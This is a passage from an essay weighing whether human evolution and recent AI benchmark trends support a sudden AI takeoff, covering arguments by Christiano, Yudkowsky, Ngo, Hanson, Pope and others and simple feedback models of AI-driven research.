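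He accepts that if evolution had been selecting for technological ability all along, the comparison would suggest that tripling an AI's computing power, with a little fine-tuning, could radically expand what it can do. His reply therefore depends on what evolution was selecting for, which is only partly known. Selection for larger brains had been going on, at least intermittently, for about 2 million years before *Homo sapiens*, and it presumably rewarded some kind of cleverness. But the longest toolmaking sequences grew over hundreds of thousands of years, as we'd expect if selection was producing fairly steady gains.

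### How much the jump can prove

Christiano also puts a limit on how far the human case should change anyone's mind. Let q be the chance, judged beforehand, that a change in what selection rewards would produce a jump like the human one even if the returns to intelligence are smooth. If there is a threshold instead, the chance of such a jump is at most 1, so the human case can raise the odds of a threshold over smooth returns by at most a factor of 1/q.

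Someone who starts with a 25 per cent belief in a threshold and sets q at one in four should end up at most 57 per cent confident in it. If q is one in fifty, the limit is 94 per cent. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that theories which explain away the few awkward facts often deserve low prior probabilities, which amounts to arguing for a small q. Nobody can measure q, but one in fifty seems too low, because the cattle example shows that sudden gains after a change in selection aren't unusual.

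Christiano doesn't dismiss the evolutionary evidence entirely. *MIRI Conversations* describes him as giving it some weight.

AI Impacts gives a similar answer in its collection of arguments for sudden AI progress, which it announced in *Will AI see sudden progress?* If evolution wasn't selecting for what humans do well, it should be possible to build a human-like but somewhat worse mind with a chimpanzee-sized brain. *Homo floresiensis*, which had a brain of about 430 cc and made stone tools, is perhaps the closest example in the fossil record.

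AI Impacts also argues that large technological jumps are rare. It had verified only about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress on a measure people cared about. Expecting AI to be an exception therefore requires a strong reason, and AI Impacts doesn't think human evolution provides one. It would change its view given evidence, for example, that individual humans are radically better than apes at something evolution was selecting for, or that individual ability rather than shared innovation explains human success.

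### Slopes, cliffs and nuclear piles

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that if evolution found a sudden gain in ability, it matters less than Christiano thinks what evolution was selecting for. The argument treats every possible brain as a point on a landscape, with its ability as the height. Evolution crosses this landscape in small steps, so if the height rose suddenly along the way, the landscape must have a cliff in it, whatever evolution was selecting for. Selecting directly for intelligence would mean always taking the steepest way up, which should reach cliffs more often and so make sudden gains more common.

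A commenter replied that the path may have been a slope rather than a cliff. Ability could have hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years, then risen quickly but steadily once selection began to favor intelligence. Fossils can help distinguish the two, since a cliff should appear as a change within a few generations and a slope as a change over thousands. Brain size fits the slope, but ability itself left no fossils and could have changed abruptly without leaving a trace in skulls.

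In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky made a stronger version of the case for a cliff. He argued that evolution adds only a modest number of genes at a time, and that every gene in our common ancestor had spread because it helped with an ape's problems. Yet a modest number of further genes produced an animal that could master metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics, none of which its ancestors had encountered. He concluded that some small change to an ape's brain must make many kinds of problem solvable at once. He agreed that the path would be at least somewhat different if someone selected directly for generality, but he objected to assuming smooth progress by default whenever the human case doesn't apply.

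His favourite comparison is a nuclear pile, the earliest kind of reactor, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, none are left after 10,000 generations. If each generation is 1.001 times as large, there are about 22 million. The two piles have almost the same design. Similarly, he says, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our brain technology but less than 10 per cent of our impact.

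Extinct hominins are a better test than chimpanzees because they were the intermediate designs. *Homo erectus* lasted well over a million years with most of a modern brain and never came close to industry, but *Homo sapiens* also spent nearly 300,000 years without coming close. A species' impact evidently lags so far behind its ability that a small impact doesn't show a small ability, so the record of *Homo erectus* supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to.

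Christiano compared the arrival of AI-led research to the moment when culture overtook genes. He thinks the natural guess is that culture overtook genetic change when the two were equally fast, not that culture was infinitely fast from the start. Yudkowsky asked when in our history they had been equally fast. Stone tools give a rough answer. In the 600,000 years before farming, the longest toolmaking sequences doubled in length at least four times as fast as brains had doubled in volume. Culture was probably already changing faster than genes, but it took most of that period to pull far ahead. This looks more like Christiano's picture, though the comparison is only suggestive because steps in making a tool and cubic centimetres of brain are different kinds of quantity.

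### Could selection have given chimpanzees culture?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply in the most detail, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He split it into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, so history would have been smoother if selection had favoured culture all along. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement, so they won't leave a comparable gap. Ngo's estimates, which he called very rough, were a 50 per cent chance that the first claim is true and 30 per cent for the second.

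For the first claim, everything depends on why other animals lack advanced culture. Ngo considers three explanations and estimates the chance that each is the most important:

- *It isn't useful to them* (40 per cent). Culture pays only for an animal that already has something like human general and social abilities.
- *Selection doesn't favour it* (45 per cent). Culture would be useful, but the benefits don't go to the individuals who evolve it.
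- *It is too complex* (15 per cent). Evolution can't produce skills such as an infant's language learning until other abilities are in place.

Only the second fits Christiano's reply well. If either of the others is right, a jump could occur even under steady selection, because one ability becomes worthwhile or possible only once other abilities reach a certain level.

Ngo supports the first explanation with work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first failure in a chain of learners comes after ten attempts on average. The average rises to 20 attempts at 95 per cent accuracy and 100 at 99 per cent. So a modest gain in memory or attention could make culture far more useful, much as in the ratchet model of skill accumulation. A commenter pointed out that some skills, such as catching a fish, are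 easier to copy than others, such as building a house. As copying improves, skills may therefore become reliably copyable one at a time, and total know-how may rise smoothly. Ngo agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive, but thought accuracy would matter more where some skills depend on others.

Ngo recognises a weakness in the second explanation. Language may be hard for selection to start, because it needs a listener as well as a speaker, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear. But many animals help one another despite similar obstacles, often beginning with relatives. Ngo still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful culture after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

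The Zambian chimpanzees fit that guess, since some learned to use the peanut box by watching others and some never did. If part of such variation is heritable, which nobody has shown, selection could act on it.

### The dispute over Ngo's two questions

One commenter thought Ngo should have changed his view more, given his own numbers. If Christiano's reply needs both claims, and they are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of being right (0.5 × 0.3). Even if the second claim were never true without the first, that chance would rise only to 30 per cent. Ngo answered that the debate was by then several levels removed from the original question. At each level he became less sure that they were arguing about the right thing, so he changed his overall view only slightly.

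Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected to the first question. He said simple changes could obviously make a chimpanzee better at culture, since that is how humans evolved. Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant what moderate selection for culture could achieve in perhaps 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations, which is a tiny part of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. He also offered a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they build one. Shah expected the monkeys' history to be much smoother than ours, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting it to be about as abrupt.

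Shah's main point was that words such as "oversight" misdescribe what happened. Someone who studies physics for years and then takes up abstract algebra will learn it unusually fast. Their ability in algebra will seem to jump because they had been studying physics until then, not because they had been learning algebra badly. Evolution likewise selected for something other than culture, whereas developers will select for usefulness. If they do, Shah would expect continuous progress even if they were no better at searching than evolution.

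Ngo worries that developers could aim at usefulness and still miss something important for a long time. Many AI researchers, for example, lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Ngo also suspects that if nobody had ever seen an animal learn from a culture, we would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed, so the eventual discovery may have a larger effect than it would have had earlier.

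Finding the idea late makes the break sharper only if the idea multiplies performance by more when more computing power is available, an assumption that Ngo's description leaves out. If the idea always doubles performance, finding it late produces a bigger jump in absolute terms but the same jump relative to the trend.

Developers may also be unable to specify what they want, so they might train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow. That would put them closer to evolution's position than Christiano assumes. Shah and Ngo could both be right, because selecting for usefulness steadily improves whatever developers try but doesn't help with ideas that nobody tries.

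### Hanson and shared culture

Hanson disputes the third premise on different grounds. He debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and 2011, and they later published both debates as a book. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, as farming and industry did, with many people building on one another's inventions. He thought humans gained their advantage once our ancestors could copy one another reliably, and that it came from shared knowledge rather than from individual brains vastly better than an ape's.

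Sharing ideas can matter more than being clever. Suppose 1,000 people each have one useful idea in a lifetime and everyone learns all of them. Each person ends up with 1,000 ideas, while someone who is ten times as inventive but lives alone has ten. The enormous difference in what they can do comes from sharing, so it would be wrong to attribute it to the returns on individual intelligence.

Critics of this view point out that human ancestors seem to have become general reasoners and culture-builders at roughly the same time, and anyone who credits only culture has to explain why. Some scientists and inventors also achieve far more than colleagues who have the same books. The timing isn't much of a problem if better brains and richer culture each favoured the other. The exceptional scientists are a fair objection to any claim that individual ability hardly matters, though they too start from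 what others have discovered.

Even if Hanson is right, there could still be a threshold in the ability to copy rather than the ability to reason, and crossing it could change a great deal. But the gains would then come only as fast as a population can discover and share things, and they would be spread across everyone who takes part. Ngo thinks this disagreement deserves more attention than the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both expect a takeoff that most people would call fast. Hanson instead expects AI to bring a steeper version of ordinary economic growth.

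### Sutskever's steeper line

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a different lesson from our ancestors in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He showed a chart of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales. Most mammals lie near one line, while human ancestors and their close relatives follow a noticeably steeper one. He took this as a precedent for AI. Developers had been getting steady gains by training larger models on more data, and as the data ran out, they might discover a new way to scale with better returns.

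A simple calculation shows how steeply brain mass rose with body mass in human evolution. If an early hominin weighed 40 kg and had a 450 g brain, and a modern human weighs 65 kg and has a 1,350 g brain, then brain mass rose in proportion to body mass to the power of about 2.3. Across mammals, the exponent is about 2/3 to 3/4. With an exponent of 2/3, the same increase in body mass would have produced a brain of only about 620 g.

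But this slope divides the growth of the brain by the growth of the body, and the two may have grown for separate reasons, so it isn't really a scaling rule. If our ancestors' bodies had stayed the same size, the line would have been vertical, but that wouldn't have shown that brains had infinite returns. The chart doesn't measure intelligence either. Humans still have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that mass.

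Sutskever's broader point has better support from a much older change. The ancestors of monkeys and apes did find a better rule when they began to pack neurons more densely, and so did the core land birds. This argument doesn't need the second or third premise, because a lineage can find a better rule without suddenly gaining power. The birds and monkeys that found one didn't take over the world, and the benefits built up over tens of millions of years.

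### What is left of the first three premises

The first premise holds almost entirely, as long as "a short time" means millions of years. The second holds for humanity over the long run, but not for any one person or for the first people with modern brains.

The evidence supports only part of the third premise. Evolution got from an ape's brain to ours with perhaps a few thousand useful genetic changes, and the search doesn't seem to have become much harder along the way. That is real evidence against a barrier just below human intelligence. The evidence that a slightly better mind can do vastly more is much weaker, because a change in what selection favored and a growing stock of shared knowledge could together explain the same history. Neither explanation rules out such a threshold, so the human case should still make one somewhat more believable. But we can't learn from it what lies above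 the human level, because no lineage has gone beyond that level.

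## Where AI development differs from natural selection

The fourth premise of the argument for a fast takeoff is that AI will pass through a region like the one between apes and humans, where a slightly better mind has vastly more power. Human evolution doesn't imply that AI will do this, because AI development works quite differently from natural selection. Developers have different ways of making minds bigger, training them, passing on what those minds learn and choosing which abilities to develop.

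### Size and training time

An animal with a bigger brain has to find extra food every day, whereas an AI developer can buy more electricity. The neurons of a human brain use about 516 kcal a day, or 25 watts, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as 4 million human brains.

Evolution and AI development differ even more in how hard it is to extend learning. A language model stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters, and training one takes computing power roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so ten times as much data takes about ten times as much computing power. In his interview with Patel, Shulman contrasts this with the short-lived animals in his childhood example, of which only one in 512 survived from 3 months to 30, the same tenfold increase. Another tenfold increase would again multiply the developer's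 computing needs by ten, but only about one in 10²⁷ of the remaining animals would survive it.

Shulman concludes that animals get far too little training for the size of their brains. He judges this by Chinchilla, a 2022 study by the AI company DeepMind of how best to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. Chinchilla suggests about 20 pieces of text (words or parts of words) for each parameter. If each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections counts as a parameter, a person should study 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces, which would take over 60 million years at one per second. The comparison is very loose, since our senses take in much more than a word per second and brains learn more from each example than language models do. But the risk of early death almost certainly cuts learning short.

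But developers have had to multiply their spending on training to keep making similar gains, and Shulman points out that they can't do so forever. Once AI takes up a large share of the economy, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the economy does.

### Choosing the target

Developers can aim directly at useful abilities, which is the basis of Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee comparison. AI training also gets much more information from each mistake than natural selection does. When a vole dies young, its good genes disappear along with its bad ones. In AI training, gradient descent calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error, then adjusts them all.

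But this works only where developers can measure success. A computer program passes or fails its tests, but nobody can quickly score a ten-year plan for running a company. AI could therefore improve steadily at programming and much less evenly at other things.

### Knowledge that outlives the learner

The deepest difference may be in what happens to knowledge. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that it explains the whole human jump. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect it often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope's argument against them runs as follows:

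1. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it has learned disappears when it dies. Only its genes reach the next generation.
2. Learning within a lifetime is enormously faster than natural selection.
3. Culture allowed humans to pass on part of what they had learned, so the results of the faster process began to accumulate.
4. AI training doesn't throw away learning on this scale, so it has no similar reserve to release.

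He supports the second and third steps with a calculation. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes shared knowledge, culture should advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. On this account, individual brains could have improved smoothly, with no threshold in the returns to intelligence.

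The calculation is too rough to support a firm conclusion. It assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, and the share of learning that enters culture is a guess. It also fits the recent past much better than the distant past. Brain volume took about 2 million years to double, so a process 100,000 times as fast would double something every 20 years. Humanity's energy use has doubled about every 40 years since 1800, which is fairly close. But the longest toolmaking sequences took up to 440,000 years to double. If Pope is right about the cause, then for most of that time people must have passed on very little of what they learned.

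His fourth step is stronger. Imitating evolution would mean training millions of small models, deleting each one and keeping only a slight change to the design. Developers instead use most of their computing power on one large run. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so it didn't need many full-sized attempts.

New models usually start from scratch, but this wastes less computing power than it seems to. If each generation uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest one (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on), so even reusing their training perfectly would save little.

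Pope goes further and says that we should stop using human evolution to forecast AI progress at all. Ruling it out completely would require us to know what caused the human jump, and we only partly do. If Henrich's ratchet model is right, a small improvement in copying could have taken humans from losing skills to accumulating them, and AI might have a similar tipping point ahead. If civilisation had instead grown steadily over 5 million years as brains grew, people would reasonably cite that as evidence for a slow takeoff, so the actual history should count as some evidence too.

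### Could AI begin to accumulate knowledge by itself?

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, replies that a culture needs people to select good ideas and build on them indefinitely, as well as pass them on. He says that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They can do this because they can judge whether an idea makes sense without anyone checking it, and they get better at this with practice.

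AI systems can do something similar where a reliable checker exists. The program AlphaZero could learn chess from millions of games against itself because the rules determined who had won. In mathematics, the Lean software can check a formal proof. But no such checker exists for law, military strategy or running a business. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models lacked a good way to correct and extend their own permanent knowledge. They could build on an idea within a single conversation, but keeping it afterwards generally required further training.

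AI has progressed quickly in mathematics since then. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that results without formal proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are strong evidence that AI can add to human knowledge in fields where a checker exists, but they don't show that it can do so elsewhere.

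Pope accepts that AI could still take off quickly, either by helping to improve AI or by gathering its own new training data. He expects a less abrupt change than the arrival of human culture, because neither route would suddenly introduce a process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it.

Shulman's figures make that less reassuring. He suggests that tens of millions of advanced chips, each running software as efficient as a skilled human researcher, could do the work of hundreds of millions of people in a field that employed tens of thousands, an increase of about 10,000 times. He doesn't expect this to happen all at once, because much weaker systems could first raise researchers' productivity by 50 or 100 per cent. The acceleration would therefore begin well before AI matched people at everything.

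### AI progress up to October 2026

AI has already passed through part of the region described in the fourth premise. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. It later estimated a rate of 14 points a year for the period since September 2024.

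Progress sped up in 2024, but the score did not jump. The earlier rate was about 8 points a year, so by September 2026 the best models were roughly 17 points above the old trend. That gain equals about two years of progress at the old rate, and it built up over more than two years. A single system would have to raise the score by about 150 points to equal ten years of progress at the recent rate, while the total rise since GPT-4 is 41 points.

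Results on a single test can look very different. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best leading model scored 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7 per cent for Astra in September. That score is comparable with the earlier ones because it comes from the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games. With software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day.

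A score can rise this steeply even when the underlying ability rises less steeply. If a game takes 50 correct moves in a row, a player who gets 90 per cent of moves right will finish 0.5 per cent of games, and one who gets 99 per cent right will finish 61 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 is scored differently, but the same effect can appear in any test where mistakes build up. Even so, cutting errors tenfold in six months would be remarkable progress.

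The AI company Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it is giving AI systems a growing share of its development work. It says this is speeding up the work, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor unaided. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. This is evidence against a takeoff already being under way at the company, but not against one starting soon.

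### How strong is the feedback?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much AI would have to help with research for progress to speed itself up without more staff or computing power. It measures the quality of algorithms by how little computing power they need to reach a given ability. By one such measure, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

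Better algorithms affect later research directly, because each discovery can make the next one easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which can help with the research. Progress speeds itself up if:

d + (c × h) > 1

A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly changes the amount of improvement made each year by d per cent. It also raises AI ability by c per cent, and each 1 per cent of ability raises the yearly improvement by h per cent, so the total effect is d + ch per cent. If d is 0.3, c is 0.5 and h is 1, the total is 0.8. The yearly improvement then grows more slowly than the algorithms, so the algorithms' percentage growth rate falls. If AI becomes twice as helpful to research, h is 2 and the total is 1.3, so the growth rate rises.

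Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents and is rising. Two of them call this calibration "very loose" in a note for the research organisation METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

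The estimate of 9 per cent per point may also be too high for research as a whole. At 14 points a year, productivity would more than triple within a year (1.09¹⁴ ≈ 3.3), which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding. The estimate comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and an engineer who writes code three times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

### What a smooth index can hide

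An index like Epoch's is good evidence about the systems it has already measured. If GPT-4's successors had suddenly become far better at most tests, the index would have shown it. But it could easily fail to show a jump in one important ability. In a simple average of 40 tests, a 60-point rise in one test raises the average by only 1.5 points.

The index also can't measure how much power each point adds. Someone tracking our ancestors' brain volume would have seen slow growth over 3 million years and nothing unusual 12,000 years ago, just before farming and the growth of cities.

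Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why a feedback threshold would be particularly hard to see. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic:

R = (χ × a) ÷ σ

Here a is how much an extra unit of AI ability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the extra unit makes further progress. Suppose an extra unit could make research 20 per cent more productive, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 12 per cent harder. R is then (20 × 0.5) ÷ 12, or 0.83, and the effects of each improvement die away. If three-quarters of the gain survives, R is 1.25 and the effects build up. Better testing and management can therefore raise R above the threshold of 1 with no change in the model.

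The formula doesn't include the overall speed of progress. As in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, what matters is whether each generation produces a larger one. Adding neutrons from outside can make a pile very active even if its own reaction would die out. Money, staff and chips can likewise drive fast AI progress even when R is below 1.

Little changes when R first passes 1. Burtsev's equation implies that at an R of 1.05, a small extra gain would take about 15 years to double, assuming 14 points of progress a year and a six-month wait before each gain feeds back into research. At an R of 1.25, it would take a little over three years. Two companies could also pass the threshold together when neither would alone. For example, if each gain leads to 0.7 of a further gain inside the company and another 0.4 at its rival, their combined R is 1.1.

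The record up to October 2026 therefore makes it less likely that AI has already gone through a sudden jump like the one in the fourth premise. It provides much less evidence about a jump that depends on AI taking over research, because that hasn't happened yet. To find out how close that point is, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and how quickly the remaining problems are getting harder.

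### When AI reaches human ability

The different senses in which human intelligence may have been hard to reach have different implications for when AI will match it. If it was improbable, engineers might need the same luck, but they can skip any lucky step that came before brains. Language models can also bypass many later ones, because they learn from text by people whose ancestors had already taken those steps. A model that passes a human exam therefore shows that developers didn't have to repeat the whole search, not that human intelligence was easy to evolve. Bad luck could still delay developers if human writing fails to convey something essential, such as the judgement that Byrnes describes.

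If intelligence was rare because its drawbacks usually outweighed its benefits, we should expect AI sooner, since companies will pay for intelligence that earns them money. In that case, the cleverest animals are a poor guide to how well simple learning methods can work in larger systems with more training.

If intelligence was complicated, AI's arrival date depends on how much design work engineers have to do. The few thousand useful genetic changes since our split from chimpanzees suggest the last stage wasn't enormous, although it built on hundreds of millions of years of earlier design. Shulman once thought engineers might have to copy the brain if they couldn't find good algorithms themselves. He says AI has instead advanced without much help from neuroscience, so developers evidently didn't need to copy most of the brain's design.

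### How fast it could go from there

We can't infer how fast AI will improve beyond human ability from the odds of a lucky accident in our evolutionary past. But a rare idea that developers found late could still cause a jump, as Ngo fears. Such an idea could take effect quickly because, as Shulman points out, better software can run on existing chips immediately, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards. A useful mutation, by contrast, has to spread through a population over many generations.

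If the obstacle for evolution was the resources intelligence requires, AI could grow quickly while investors were willing to pay, then slow down as money, chips or electricity ran short. That could produce a fast rise without any threshold in intelligence.

The consequences of complexity are the most disputed. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research became 18 times less productive, and only a huge increase in staff and money kept computers improving at the old rate. Thorstad also warns against extending steep growth curves into the future. A 1960 model of world population fitted past growth well but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

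Shulman uses the same chip data to argue for acceleration. Over roughly that period, he says, computing power per dollar rose a million-fold, or about 20 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore brought nearly five doublings of computing power per dollar. If AI did the research, each doubling of computing power would also double the number of researchers, which would far more than offset the growing difficulty of further improvements.

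Both readings are right about the past, and they differ because the researchers Thorstad describes were human. Shulman's conclusion depends on AI being able to replace nearly all of the inputs to research. If progress also needs factories or long experiments, those will limit its speed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy with fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that adding more AI systems to a problem brings more repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

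The time it takes to build a new system also limits the speed of takeoff. In Burtsev's model, if R is 2 and each gain takes six months to feed back into research, an extra gain can't double faster than every six months, however much computing power developers add. A takeoff within days would need a much shorter cycle, which is conceivable if AI can improve software without training a new model from scratch.

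### Would AI stop near human level?

The biological ceilings give no reason to expect this. An AI doesn't have to forage, give birth or survive a long childhood, so the feeding limit and the grey ceiling don't apply to it. Long wires slow down computers as well as brains, but far less. In the 30 milliseconds a slow nerve signal takes to travel 15 cm, light in an optical fibre travels about 6,000 km.

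Human brains seem to have stopped growing when the drawbacks of a larger brain matched the benefits for hunter-gatherers. Limits on chips and electricity are unlikely to stop AI at the same level of ability.

A better reason to expect a slowdown near human level is that AI learns so much from people. Text by human experts contains few examples of thinking far better than theirs, and human judges may struggle to recognise such thinking when they see it. Human ability is unlikely to be the stopping point where success is easy to check. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was first trained on human games. AlphaZero started with only the rules and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, which worked because every game had a clear winner. In fields that depend on slow experiments or human judgement, AI could stay near human level for longer.
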